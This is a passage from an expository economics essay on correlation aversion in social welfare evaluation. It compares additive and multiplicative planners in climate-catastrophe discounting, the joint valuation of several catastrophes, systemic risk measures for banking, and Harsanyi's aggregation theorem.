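The second is the multiplicative utility from earlier sections, with dates as the coordinates and no θ. Bommier and colleagues require that the planner's preferences about the future don't depend on the past or the calendar date, and that, when there is no risk, trade-offs between two dates don't depend on what happens at other dates. An expected-utility maximiser who meets both conditions can have pure time preference or an aversion to correlation between dates, but not both.

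The multiplicative planner still discounts the future. Extra consumption at an early date benefits people even if the collapse comes soon. Total utility is low in that case, so a correlation-averse planner values the extra consumption most there. Extra consumption at a late date benefits people only in worlds that have already had many good years. Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber made this point in a 2008 paper, *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?* Their planner discounts because of the risk of collapse and doesn't give any generation less weight for being born later.

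If consumption and the hazard are constant, the additive planner discounts future consumption at the rate θ + μ, and the multiplicative planner discounts it at μ + a × u(c). The rates are equal when a = θ/u(c). With that value of *a*, both planners save the same amount in the long run if they treat the hazard as fixed, and we couldn't tell them apart by observing only the interest rate.

### The value of a lower hazard

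The planners disagree about how much consumption to give up for a lower hazard. Suppose again that consumption and the hazard are constant, and let u be the utility of a year's consumption and u′ its marginal utility.

1. The expected utility of the future is u/(μ + θ) for the additive planner and u/(μ + au) for the multiplicative one. This is what a collapse would destroy, so it measures the benefit of a slightly lower hazard today.
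2. An extra unit of consumption today is worth u′ to the additive planner. To the multiplicative planner it is worth u′ × μ/(μ + au), because it adds less the more good years follow.
3. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the consumption each planner would trade for a lower hazard. This is u/[u′(μ + θ)] for the additive planner and u/(u′μ) for the multiplicative one.
4. The multiplicative planner's value is therefore (μ + θ)/μ = 1 + θ/μ times as high.

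The table assumes a time preference of 1.5% a year. The last column shows the share of one year's utility that the additive planner would give up to remove that year's hazard.

| Yearly hazard | Multiplicative value as a multiple of additive value | Additive planner's sacrifice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.5 | 40% |
| 0.1% | 16 | 6.25% |
| 0.001% | 1,501 | 0.07% |

The multiplicative planner would sacrifice nearly all of the year's utility in every row. To avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of collapse this year, this planner would let everyone live as badly for the year as they would after a collapse.

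That willingness is less strange given how much is at stake. With a hazard of 0.001%, civilisation lasts another 100,000 years on average, so removing one year's hazard saves one expected year of civilisation. The multiplicative planner is willing to give up a year in exchange. An additive planner with θ = 1.5% gives almost no weight to anything more than a few centuries away.

In this case, though, the multiplicative planner's discount rate comes mostly from unlikely early collapses. If *a* is set to match a time preference of 1.5%, about 95% of the value of extra consumption today comes from worlds that collapse within 200 years, although the chance of such a collapse is only 0.2%.

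### Simulations of climate policy

Bommier and colleagues fit their model to DICE, William Nordhaus's widely used model of the climate and the economy. They use its time preference rate of 1.5% a year, its cost of reducing emissions, and its initial stock of carbon in the atmosphere, which is 809 billion tonnes, compared with 596 billion before industrialization. A collapse cuts consumption per person to $1,000 a year, about 85% below its initial level. The simulations leave out all other damage from climate change.

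With no effect of emissions on the hazard, the two planners' paths for consumption and capital are almost identical. They stay almost identical after an unexpected 5% rise in productivity. (The paper lists *a* as 0.0014, but its other parameters imply that matching the two planners takes a value of about 0.017.)

The simulations then add a hazard that rises with the carbon stock, on top of a natural hazard of 0.001% a year. When the stock is three times its pre-industrial level, the added hazard is 0.01% a year under the low risk profile and 1% a year under the high risk profile.

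| | Additive planner | Multiplicative planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low risk | Never adopts cleaner technology; carbon stock stays close to its path without climate policy | Adopts cleaner technology after 15 periods; stock stays below 1,200 billion tonnes, about twice the pre-industrial level |
| High risk | Adopts no cleaner technology at first; added hazard reaches about 0.02% a year by 2100 | Immediately diverts about 40% of output to cutting emissions; added hazard stays below 0.001% |

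Under low risk, the additive planner reduces emissions only by accumulating slightly less capital. Under high risk, the planner accepts a hazard high enough that, if the hazard stayed at its 2100 level, civilisation would have roughly an 80% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

The additive planner's paths under high risk are close to the multiplicative planner's under low risk. Bommier and colleagues conclude that switching from additive to multiplicative utility has about the same effect on policy as multiplying the hazard by 100. The formula 1 + θ/μ may explain this, since it equals 101 when θ is 1.5% and μ is 0.015%, which is around the hazard in these simulations. The factor of 100 is therefore specific to these values. It would be much smaller if the hazard were higher, and also smaller if the additive planner were more patient.

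The severity of the collapse matters just as much. Lowering post-collapse consumption from $1,000 to $500 changes the paths only a little. Lowering it to $10, which Bommier and colleagues suggest might represent extinction, has about the same effect on either planner as moving from low to high risk. With their utility function, the cut to $10 makes the utility lost in a collapse about 160 times as large. Nobody knows what consumption level represents extinction, so we can't use the simulations to determine how much either planner should spend.

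### How much of the gap comes from correlation?

The multiplicative planner differs from the additive planner in being averse to correlation and in having no pure time preference. At constant consumption and hazard, the multiplicative planner's value of risk reduction is u/(u′μ), which doesn't contain *a* and equals what an additive planner with θ = 0 would pay.

This happens because aversion to correlation lowers the value of the future and the value of extra consumption today by the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. Both later good years and extra consumption today add less when the total is already high.

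To separate the two differences, we need a planner who can have both time preference and correlation aversion. Bommier and colleagues mention a suitable class, the "risk-sensitive" preferences of Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, which are a form of recursive utility and so give up expected utility. At constant consumption and hazard, the value J of the future then satisfies

u = θJ + μ(e^(aJ) − 1)/a,

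and the value of a lower hazard is (e^(aJ) − 1)/(au′). For a hazard of 0.1% a year, the next table expresses this value in years of present utility, with the discount rate in brackets. The correlation-averse planners have *a* set so that a × u is 1.5%.

| | No time preference | Time preference of 1.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral to correlation | 1,000 (0.1%) | 62.5 (1.6%) |
| Averse to correlation | 1,000 (1.6%) | 97.7 (1.75%) |

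Most of the difference between the two planners in the original comparison, at the top right and bottom left, comes from time preference. Dropping time preference from the additive planner raises the value 16-fold, which accounts for the whole gap. Adding correlation aversion while keeping time preference raises the value by a factor of 1.6, or 1.7 if the hazard is 0.001%.

Stronger correlation aversion can raise the value of a lower hazard further. Suppose we halve time preference to 0.75% and choose *a* to keep the discount rate at 1.6%. The value of a lower hazard is then 318 years of utility, compared with 118 for an additive planner with the same time preference. There is no single correct way to attribute shares of the increase to lower time preference and stronger correlation aversion, because the effect of each depends on the strength of the other.

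The simulation results also depend on time preference. Bommier and colleagues ran the simulations again with θ = 0.1%, the rate Nicholas Stern used in his 2007 review of climate economics, and matched the two planners again. The planners' paths nearly coincided, mainly because the additive planner now cut emissions much more, while the multiplicative planner's policy barely changed. Even with similar paths, the planners can value risk reduction very differently. At a hazard of 0.01%, the formula still puts the multiplicative value 11 times higher. Time preference also has a large effect in ordinary climate models. *Meta-emulation* (2025), a statistical analysis of published estimates of the harm from carbon emissions, finds that one more percentage point of time preference lowers the median estimate by $66 per tonne of carbon and the 95th percentile by $329.

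Correlation aversion does change what we can infer from interest rates. For an additive planner, the value of a lower hazard is u/u′ divided by the discount rate. An additive planner who takes a discount rate of 1.5% from the market must therefore put a low value on preventing a collapse. A high value would require a low discount rate, which implies much higher saving. The bottom-left planner in the table, however, has both a high discount rate and a high value of prevention. The published version of the study, *Models-as-usual for unusual risks?* (Bommier, Lanz and Zuber, 2015), draws the more limited conclusion that a fairly high discount rate may be compatible with large cuts in emissions.

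### Climate models with recursive utility

Other climate economists have kept time preference and replaced the expected sum with recursive utility, usually in the Epstein-Zin form. The usual reason, given in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), is that the additive utility in DICE doesn't explain how much people pay to avoid risk.

The most detailed of these models is DSICE, a version of DICE with random shocks. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risk* (Cai, Judd and Lontzek, 2017) uses it to estimate the social cost of carbon, the economic loss from emitting one more tonne. The model includes a tipping point, an irreversible change such as the melting of an ice sheet, which becomes more likely as the planet warms. In the paper's main example, the tipping point eventually reduces output by 5% on average, and including it raises the social cost of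 carbon from $94 to $188.

That doubling doesn't measure an attitude to correlation, because a tipping point also increases expected damage, which an additive planner would count too. A better comparison keeps the tipping point and changes only risk aversion. With an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of 0.5, Epstein-Zin utility is additive when relative risk aversion is 2.

| Eventual loss of output from tipping | Risk aversion 2 (additive) | Risk aversion 10 |
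| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% on average, size uncertain | $61 | $61 |
| 10%, size known | $74 | $87 |
| 10% on average, size uncertain | $75 | $107 |

In these examples the damage takes about five years to unfold. If it takes 200 years instead, the figures in the last row are $63 and $65. With a more likely tipping point and fast damage, they are $94 and $144, an increase of about 50%. That is far less than a factor of 100, but the examples model a 10% loss of output, which is much milder than a collapse, and the planners all have the same time preference.

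Even an increase of half isn't purely an effect of correlation, since higher risk aversion also changes the planner's attitudes to single-date risk and early information. Cai and colleagues' additive figures rise slightly when the size of the damage becomes uncertain, from $74 to $75 here and from $91 to $94 with the more likely tipping point, although they write that only the mean damage matters with separable preferences, not its variance. We should expect some increase, because uncertain damage spreads out the marginal distribution of consumption at later dates, which changes expected utility when the utility function is concave.

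Higher risk aversion can also lower the social cost of carbon. Cai and colleagues run DSICE with persistent random shocks to economic growth and no tipping point:

| Elasticity of substitution | No growth risk | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | $37 | $39 | $60 |
| 1.5 | $94 | $86 | $61 |

A very risk-averse planner acts almost as if growth will be poor. If the elasticity is low, the planner wants to keep consumption even over time, so poor growth prospects are a reason to invest more now, including in cutting emissions. If the elasticity is high, the planner cares less about evenness and invests less in cutting emissions when growth prospects are poor. So a planner who dislikes persistent bad times won't necessarily spend more on the climate, because the decision depends on whether the spending pays off in those times.

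*The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (Cai and Lontzek, 2019), a later version of this work, again finds that economic and climate risks both substantially affect the social cost of carbon.

Other models differ in how much risk aversion matters. *Discounting the Future on Climate Change* (Olijslager and van Wijnbergen) adds random climate disasters and finds that risk aversion and the elasticity of substitution are the most important parameters. *The Social Cost of Carbon under Climate Volatility Risk* (Lin and van Wijnbergen, 2023) finds that, under recursive utility, the prospect of more frequent and intense weather extremes substantially raises the social cost of carbon. *EZ utility in DICE 2013* adds Epstein-Zin utility to DICE and finds that the results hardly depend on risk aversion. The paper suggests that DICE may be a poor model of catastrophe because it assumes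 that people can stabilise the climate quickly and with certainty at a known cost.

These results are compatible if they depend on how bad the worst outcomes are. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that separating risk aversion from the elasticity changes the best carbon tax only when there is risk, and that high risk aversion raises the social cost of carbon when emissions make very low consumption more likely. A model without such outcomes can't show how a planner would respond to them.

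### Why several catastrophes can't be valued one at a time

Climate change is only one possible cause of a collapse. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, ask which of several catastrophes a society should prevent when prevention is expensive. Their planner maximises discounted expected utility, so it is neutral to correlation between outcomes at different dates. But all the catastrophes reduce the same total consumption, so the value of preventing one depends on the others.

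The simplest example has two dates, with consumption of 1 today. Two catastrophes will each halve consumption at the later date unless society prevents them. Utility is −1/c, and there is no discounting. Society would give up 40% of consumption at both dates to prevent just one of them, but only 60% to prevent both. If there were only one catastrophe to begin with, society would give up only 33% to prevent it, since later consumption would be higher and each unit of it less valuable.

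Suppose preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption at both dates. Each project passes a cost-benefit test by itself, because 35% is less than 40%.

| | Total utility |
| --- | --- |
| Prevent neither | −5 |
| Prevent one | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | −4.73 |

Society should prevent exactly one, and it doesn't matter which because they are identical. Paying for the first project makes people poorer, so a second sacrifice of 35% hurts them more.

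In the full model, catastrophes of different types arrive at random and independently, and each arrival permanently reduces consumption by some fraction. Let γ be relative risk aversion, w_i the share of consumption that society would give up forever to eliminate catastrophe i if it eliminated no others, and τ_i the share it would actually have to give up. Martin and Pindyck convert these shares into utility, for γ above 1:

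B_i = (1 − w_i)^(1−γ) − 1 and K_i = (1 − τ_i)^(1−γ) − 1.

The best set of catastrophes to eliminate is the one that maximises

(1 + sum of the B_i)/(product of the (1 + K_i)).

The benefits add up, while the costs multiply because each project takes a share of the consumption left after the others. If society is already eliminating the first catastrophe, comparing this expression with and without the second project shows that the second catastrophe is worth eliminating only if B_2/K_2 is greater than 1 + B_1. Suppose γ = 3, society would pay 60% of consumption to eliminate the first catastrophe and 20% to eliminate the second, and eliminating the second costs 10%. Then B_2/K_2 is about 2.4 and 1 + B_1 is 6.25, so society should not eliminate the second, even though the benefit of doing so appears to be twice the cost.

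Choosing the best project first and then adding others also doesn't work. Martin and Pindyck give an example in which one catastrophe has B = 1 and K = 0.5, and two others each have B = 0.6 and K = 0.25. Eliminating the first alone scores 1.33, and eliminating all three scores 1.37. Eliminating only the second and third scores highest, at 1.41. In general, a planner has to compare every possible combination.

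The exception is logarithmic utility, where γ = 1. A project is then worthwhile exactly when w_i is greater than τ_i, regardless of what society does about the other catastrophes. Because each catastrophe multiplies consumption by a fraction, logarithmic utility at each date is additive across catastrophes. When γ is above 1, utility is multiplicative across them, with *a* equal to γ − 1.

So the same planner can be neutral to correlation between outcomes at different dates but averse to correlation between catastrophes at the same date. Suppose consumption at a given date is 1, and two catastrophes each have a 10% chance of halving it. With utility −1/c, expected utility is −1.3 if the catastrophes always strike together and −1.2 if they never do. With log utility, the two cases are equally good.

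Martin and Pindyck also apply their rule to rough estimates for seven catastrophes. With γ = 2, society would pay 34% of consumption to eliminate all seven, while the amounts it would pay to eliminate each one alone add up to 46%.

| | Cost, share of consumption | Willingness to pay, γ = 2 | Eliminate if γ = 2? | Willingness to pay, γ = 4 | Eliminate if γ = 4? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
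| Mega-virus | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Floods | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

Each of these projects would pass a cost-benefit test on its own at either level of risk aversion. Climate change moves from "no" to "yes" because greater risk aversion gives more weight to severe losses, and its assumed catastrophe is rare but severe, with an expected 20% loss of consumption. Bioterrorism attacks are ten times as frequent in these estimates but much less damaging.

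The estimates for terrorism and viruses are largely guesswork. They also convert deaths into lost consumption, treating the death of a given fraction of the population as at least as bad as losing five times that fraction of consumption. Rheinberger and Treich point out that economic models of climate catastrophe generally treat society as a single consumer facing uncertain consumption. Such a model can compare catastrophes that reduce this consumption, but it has no separate variable for each person who might die, so it can't represent a view about whether their deaths should be correlated.

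## How does the additive assumption change the measurement of risk in a banking system?

Let each coordinate xi equal 1 if bank i fails and 0 if it survives. A regulator with additive utility who treats the banks alike minimises the expected number of failures. Suppose each of two banks has a 10% chance of failing this year.

| | Never together | Independent | Always together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
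| No failures | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| One failure | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| Two failures | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Expected failures | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expected cost if k failures cost k² | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

The last row applies if two failures together do four times as much harm as one. More generally, if a single failure does 1 unit of harm and a double failure does m units, the expected harm is 0.2 + q(m − 2), where q is the chance that both banks fail. The additive regulator has m = 2, so expected harm does not depend on q. A regulator with m above 2 is averse to joint failures, which is the banking equivalent of catastrophe aversion over deaths.

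### When every bank diversifies

Banks' investment choices affect both q and their own chances of failure. In *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011), Nicholas Beale and colleagues modeled banks that divide their money among assets whose values change at random. A bank fails if its losses exceed a threshold. Each bank can make itself safer by spreading its money over the assets, but if all the banks spread it in the same way, they fail at the same time. A regulator who gives extra weight to multiple failures therefore wants a different allocation from the one the banks would choose.

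Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, makes a similar argument using two banks and two assets, which is simple enough to work out by hand. Cadenas, Gzyl and Park (2020), in *How dark is the dark side of diversification?*, give the formulas. The value of each asset is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, independently of the other, and we let a bank fail if its portfolio is worth less than 0.1. Each bank starts with one of the assets and moves a share r of its money into the other. For r between 0.1 and 0.5,

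- each bank fails with probability 0.005/(r(1 − r)), and
- both fail with probability 0.01/(1 − r).

Without diversification (r = 0), each bank fails 10% of the time and both fail 1% of the time. With full diversification (r = 0.5), the banks are identical, so they always fail together, which happens 2% of the time. Diversification therefore cuts each bank's chance of failure by a factor of five but doubles the chance that both fail.

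The expected cost is lowest at r = 1/(1 + √(m − 1)) when m is below 82, and at r = 0 when m is above 82.

| Cost of a double failure (m) | Best share in the other asset | Each bank's chance of failure | Chance that both fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (additive) | 50% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 37% | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 27% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| 16 | 21% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% | 1.0% |

The additive regulator wants what each bank wants for itself, so it faces no dilemma. As m rises, the regulator wants the banks to be less alike, and Wagner shows that the best degree of diversification can be arbitrarily low. In this example, though, m must be very large to justify giving up most of the diversification. With m = 4, full diversification has an expected cost of 0.080, only 7% above the minimum, compared with 0.22 for no diversification.

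These allocations change each bank's own chance of failure as well as the correlation between failures. To isolate correlation, suppose there are four such assets and each bank splits its money equally between two of them. Each bank then has a 2% chance of failure. The chance that both fail is 2% if they choose the same pair and 0.04% if they choose pairs with no asset in common. A regulator with additive utility is indifferent between the two cases because each bank's chance of failure is the same in both.

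Beale and colleagues accordingly suggest giving banks incentives to diversify differently from one another. They find that two system-wide quantities, the banks' exposure to risk and the diversity of their portfolios, largely explain the expected cost of multiple failures in their model systems. But holding different portfolios can make each bank more likely to fail. If two banks both spread their money over all four assets, they always fail together, but only about 0.1% of the time. This arrangement is better than having them hold different pairs of assets, unless a double failure is at least 59 times as bad as a single one.

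In these models, banks fail together because they hold the same assets, not because one bank's failure causes another's. The models assume that a joint failure costs more than the same failures would if they happened separately. Making the banks' portfolios differ would therefore reduce the risk of joint failure, while restricting loans between banks would have no effect.

Cadenas and colleagues object that the case against diversification depends on how we measure risk. They use value at risk, which is the loss a bank will not exceed at a given confidence level. At 99% confidence, full diversification cuts each bank's value at risk from 0.09 to 0.03. For the whole system, they add the two banks' positions and measure the risk of the total. They conclude that, measured this way, diversification has no downside.

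But if both banks exchange the same share of their assets, the total doesn't change, so no measure of the total could detect the exchange. Adding the positions also lets one bank's gains cancel the other's losses. If one undiversified bank's asset is worth 0.05 and the other's is worth 0.9, the total looks healthy even though the first bank has failed. The result comes more from adding the banks' positions together than from the choice of value at risk.

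### Why might two failures cost more than twice as much as one?

One possible reason is that failing banks have to sell their assets, and prices fall further when many sell at once. Wagner (2009), in *Efficient Asset Allocations in the Banking Sector and Financial Regulation*, models a large number of banks that each choose a mix of two assets. If a bank's assets are worth less than its deposits, depositors run and the bank sells everything at a discount that grows with the number of banks selling. The banks' total losses from these sales are smallest only if every possible mix is in use, including portfolios with only one asset.

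However, a low price also benefits the buyer. If the buyers can use the assets equally well and there are no wider social costs, Wagner finds that the banks' own choices are efficient. Banks tend to be too different if transferring assets wastes more value when more of them change hands, and too similar if joint failures harm the rest of the economy, for instance by making it hard for firms to borrow. So a regulator can't justify a penalty on similar portfolios just by showing that banks lose more when they fail together.

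Even within the banking sector, the effect of one bank's choice on the others is ambiguous. A bank that moves towards the average portfolio becomes more like the banks on the other side of the average, but less like those that are more specialised than it is. Wagner finds that the best policy may push banks near the average closer to it and more specialised banks further away.

Depositors provide another reason. *Inefficient Diversification* argues that when banks diversify, they can increase the total risk their depositors face, and that joint failures may be socially inefficient if depositors are risk-averse. Someone with savings in both banks is in the same position as the investor with two shares, because their utility depends on their total savings. Deposit insurance would protect this person without changing either bank's portfolio, but someone else would then bear the loss.

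Joint shocks can also cause failures that separate shocks would not. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks Revisited* (2026) includes a planner whose loss is a multiple of the expected number of liquidated banks plus the cost of making banks' income easier to pledge to creditors. This planner is neutral to correlation between liquidations, but correlation between shocks can still affect its loss by changing how many banks are liquidated. If a shock hits one of two linked banks, that bank can survive when their combined pledgeable income reaches some level θ, but if shocks hit both, they need 2θ to survive together.

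Suppose each bank can pledge θ/2 and has a 10% chance of a shock. Expected liquidations are zero if the shocks never coincide, 0.02 if they are independent and 0.2 if they always coincide. As in the example of the two towns with boats, the planner cares about correlation between the shocks because it changes each bank's chance of liquidation. One remedy is to keep the shocks from coinciding. Another is to raise each bank's pledgeable income to θ, which would save both banks even in a joint shock.

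Which remedy works depends on how losses spread. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025), a review, reports that empirical studies of banking systems find more contagion through overlapping portfolios than through interbank lending. Limits on interbank lending may therefore leave the larger source of contagion in place. *Mapping Microscopic and Systemic Risks in TradFi and DeFi* (2025), another review, notes that banks have strong incentives to align their portfolios with those of their counterparties.

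The case for making banks' portfolios differ also depends on how banks sell assets. *Market Efficient Portfolios in a Systemic Economy* (2020) finds that diversification within each bank reduces distortion in asset prices only if the banks differ enough from one another. But in simulations in *Price mediated contagion through capital ratio requirements with VWAP liquidation prices* (2019), the usual trade-off between diversification and diversity disappears when each bank chooses what to sell to minimise its own loss, given what the others sell.

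### Combining the banks before measuring risk

*An Axiomatic Approach to Systemic Risk* (Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi, 2013) sets out a general way to measure the risk of a whole system. It starts with a table of each bank's profit or loss in each possible scenario. An aggregation function turns the losses in each scenario into a single number, and a base risk measure combines these numbers across scenarios.

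They prove that a systemic risk measure has this structure exactly when it satisfies certain conditions. The most distinctive, preference consistency, requires that if one economy's pattern of losses is at least as bad as another's in every scenario, the first economy is at least as risky overall. Other conditions require that larger losses never reduce risk and that doubling every loss doubles the risk.

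One of their examples is the expected total loss of the banks that lose money, without subtracting the profits of the rest. If the probabilities are those implied by market prices, this is the price of insuring deposits. The measure is an additive utility function with its sign reversed, so it is neutral to correlation.

Replacing the expected value with expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst cases, makes the measure sensitive to correlation, even if the aggregation function is still a sum. If each failure causes a loss of 1, the average loss in the worst 10% of cases is 1 when our two banks never fail together, 1.1 when they are independent and 2 when they always fail together. This measure isn't an expected utility, because whether an outcome is included in the average depends on how bad the other possible outcomes are.

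The squared cost we began with doesn't fit these conditions, since doubling every loss quadruples it. The doubling condition and the convexity of the aggregation function together imply that two simultaneous losses count for no more than the sum of the two taken separately. If banks can only lose money or break even, a regulator who takes the expected value of such a function never prefers separate failures to joint ones. Chen and colleagues note that a similar decomposition holds without the doubling condition.

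Spare capital matters, as their contagion example shows. Suppose two banks each owe half of their debt to the other. If one suffers an outside loss, it pays its creditors less, so the other may have to pay less too.

| Total missed payments | One bank loses 1 | Both banks lose 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No spare capital | 2 | 4 |
| A bank without an outside loss has 0.5 to spare | 1 | 4 |

In the first row, contagion doubles the damage, but two losses together are exactly twice as bad as one. In the second row, two losses together are four times as bad as one, because no sound bank remains to stop the contagion.

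The regulator in this model can also inject outside money. If each unit costs 1.5, covering a single loss in the second row isn't worthwhile, because it prevents missed payments of only 1. Covering both losses costs 3 and prevents missed payments of 4, so the regulator should rescue the banks only when both have losses at the same time.

### Systemic expected shortfall

Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring Systemic Risk*, assume that the rest of the economy suffers when the banking sector as a whole has too little capital. If W is the banks' total capital, A their total assets and z the required ratio of capital to assets, the social cost is

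e × (zA − W) if W is below zA, and zero otherwise,

where e measures the severity of the damage. One bank's failure in a well-capitalised system therefore imposes no such cost. Acharya and colleagues give the example of Barings, a British bank that failed in 1995. The Dutch bank ING bought it and took on its liabilities, with little disruption. They contrast this with Lehman Brothers, which failed in 2008 when the whole system was short of capital.

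Suppose each of our two banks has a 10% chance of being one unit short of its required capital, and otherwise has one unit to spare. If one bank's surplus can offset the other's shortfall, the system's expected shortfall is zero when the banks are never short together, 0.02 when they are independent and 0.2 when they are always short together. The expected sum of their separate shortfalls is 0.2 in every case. The system's shortfall is a nonlinear function of the banks' combined capital, so the regulator can dislike correlation and still maximize expected utility.

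A bank's systemic expected shortfall is the average amount by which its capital falls below the required level in a crisis, meaning when W is below zA. Acharya and colleagues show that the regulator can align banks' incentives with a tax that has two main parts:

- the bank's chance of default times its expected loss in default, scaled by the share of its debt that the government guarantees and the cost of public money, and
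- the chance of a crisis times the bank's systemic expected shortfall, scaled by e.

Both parts are also divided by the bank's cost of capital. The first part depends only on the bank's own risk. In our example, the second part is ten times as high when the banks are always short together as when they are independent, because a crisis is ten times as likely and each bank is one unit short in a crisis either way. The banks' contributions add up to the system's expected shortfall, but the measure isn't additive in the theorem's sense, because each contribution depends on the joint distribution.

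This measure lets one bank's spare capital offset another's shortfall. Chen and colleagues object to such netting because a regulator usually can't take money from one firm to support another. Columbia Business School's *Unraveling Systemic Risk* quotes Moallemi making the same point. But if the regulator ignores spare capital and takes the expected sum of the shortfalls, the measure becomes neutral to correlation again. Netting can make sense even without transfers if sound banks can buy a failed bank or lend to its customers, though how far they can do so is an empirical question.

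Acharya and colleagues don't model how a shortage of capital harms the economy, but they consider their assumption consistent with contagion, fire sales and runs. The tax encourages banks to hold more capital and to avoid losses that coincide with other banks' losses, which helps under any of these explanations. The regulator can't use it to decide whether to break links between banks or support asset prices once a crisis has begun.

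To estimate the measure before a crisis, they use a bank's leverage and its average share return on the market's worst 5% of days. In June 2007, Bear Stearns had the highest leverage of the large US financial firms and the third-largest average loss on those days, 3.15%. It also ranked first in estimated systemic expected shortfall, followed by Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae, Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch. This ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because they fitted the weights on leverage and market losses to what happened in the crisis.

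In the US government's 2009 stress tests of 19 large banks, the capital shortfall that regulators found at each bank, as a share of core capital, had a correlation of 0.60 with the bank's losses on the market's worst days and 0.32 with its leverage. Acharya and colleagues also find that a bank's volatility and its average loss on its own worst days explain little about which firms contributed to the crisis.

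### Assessing banks one at a time

Whether a measure of systemic risk reflects correlation can depend on whether it combines the banks' losses before or after measuring risk. The conventional approach, according to *Meyer risk measures* (2025), is to combine them first. *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems* (2025) proposes measuring each unit's risk first and then combining the results, and describes this order as better suited to some systems. But if each unit's risk depends only on its own distribution of losses, the result ignores correlation between units, as it does when a curved function is applied after taking the expectation.

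A regulator can measure the risk of the whole system and still set a requirement for each bank. *Can Nash inform capital requirements?* (2025) uses a game between the banks to divide a system-wide capital requirement among them, and the method applies to all the systemic risk measures in the earlier literature. Correlation can then affect the total capital the banks must hold, if the underlying risk measure responds to it.

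Current US rules for the largest banks start from individual failures. The Federal Reserve's *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* explains the extra capital that global systemically important banks must hold. The surcharge is meant to bring the expected systemic loss from such a bank's failure closer to that of a less important bank. If one bank's failure would do five times as much damage as another's, its chance of failure should be about a fifth as high.

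The calculation multiplies one bank's chance of failure by the estimated damage from that failure. The damage estimate can include harm that spreads to other banks, but the calculation has no term for the chance that several banks fail together. In 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed changing some coefficients in the surcharge formula and adjusting them annually. New coefficients can raise or lower a bank's surcharge, but the formula would need a measure of portfolio overlap to charge two banks more because their portfolios overlap.

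## Should a rational or fair decision-maker care about correlation?

An agent can dislike correlation and still satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so expected-utility theory is no basis for calling the attitude irrational. The best-known argument for indifference to correlation adds a moral premise, the ex ante Pareto principle. Under this principle, one option is socially better than another if it gives everyone better prospects, judged before anyone knows how the risk will turn out.

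### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi (1955) proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that if individuals and society all maximise expected utility, and society follows the ex ante Pareto principle, then social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. For two people, this follows quickly from results in earlier sections, provided the principle also covers ties, so that if each person finds two options equally good, society does too.

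1. A person's expected utility depends only on the marginal distribution of their own utility. If two gambles have the same marginals, each person is indifferent between them, so society must be indifferent as well.
2. An expected-utility maximiser who is indifferent between all gambles with the same marginals has additive utility. Social utility is therefore g1(u1) + g2(u2), where u1 and u2 are the two people's utilities.
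3. Now hold u2 fixed. The first person is indifferent between a sure utility of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2, so society must be too. The same goes for any other gamble and its average, which makes g1 a straight line. Holding u1 fixed does the same for g2.

Harsanyi read the theorem as support for utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013), in *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation*, point out that it is equally an impossibility result for anyone who wants to give priority to the worst off. The same is true for anyone who cares about correlation between people's utilities, because step 1 rules out sensitivity to this correlation before the sum appears.

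### A planner who overrules everyone

Suppose a coin toss determines the utilities of two people, and a planner takes the square root of their total utility before averaging over heads and tails.

| | Heads | Tails | Each person's expected utility | Planner's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opposite sides | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Common coin | 1.1 each | 0 each | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Sure half | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 0.5 | 1 |

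Both people prefer the common coin to opposite sides, but the planner overrules them. The planner would object until the prize on the common coin reached 2, which would double each person's expected utility relative to opposite sides. If *a* is above about 0.69, a planner with multiplicative utility over the total would reject the common coin however large the prize, because this utility function has a ceiling and an even chance of reaching it is worth less than a sure total of 1.

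The planner's preference for the sure half over the common coin is harder to defend. The two people end up equal either way, so the planner can't say that the coin is unfair to one of them. Both want to take the risk, and the planner won't let them. Bommier and colleagues acknowledge that their multiplicative planner may sacrifice individuals' expected welfare to reduce aggregate risk, and they don't claim that its preferences are more appropriate than the additive planner's.

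A disaster for everyone may also destroy something else, such as a language, but that is a separate loss and doesn't give the planner a reason to care about correlation between people's utilities. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, suspects that avoiding common disasters appeals to us because we imagine a disaster for one generation endangering the next. If the population already includes future generations, the planner has counted their losses.

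### Does agreement count when nobody knows who will lose?

Fleurbaey nevertheless rejects the full ex ante Pareto principle. In one of the paper's examples, Ann and Bob can either toss a coin that gives the winner a utility of 4 and the loser 0, or take 2 each. Both are indifferent between these options, but if the sure amount is lowered to 1.9, both prefer the toss.

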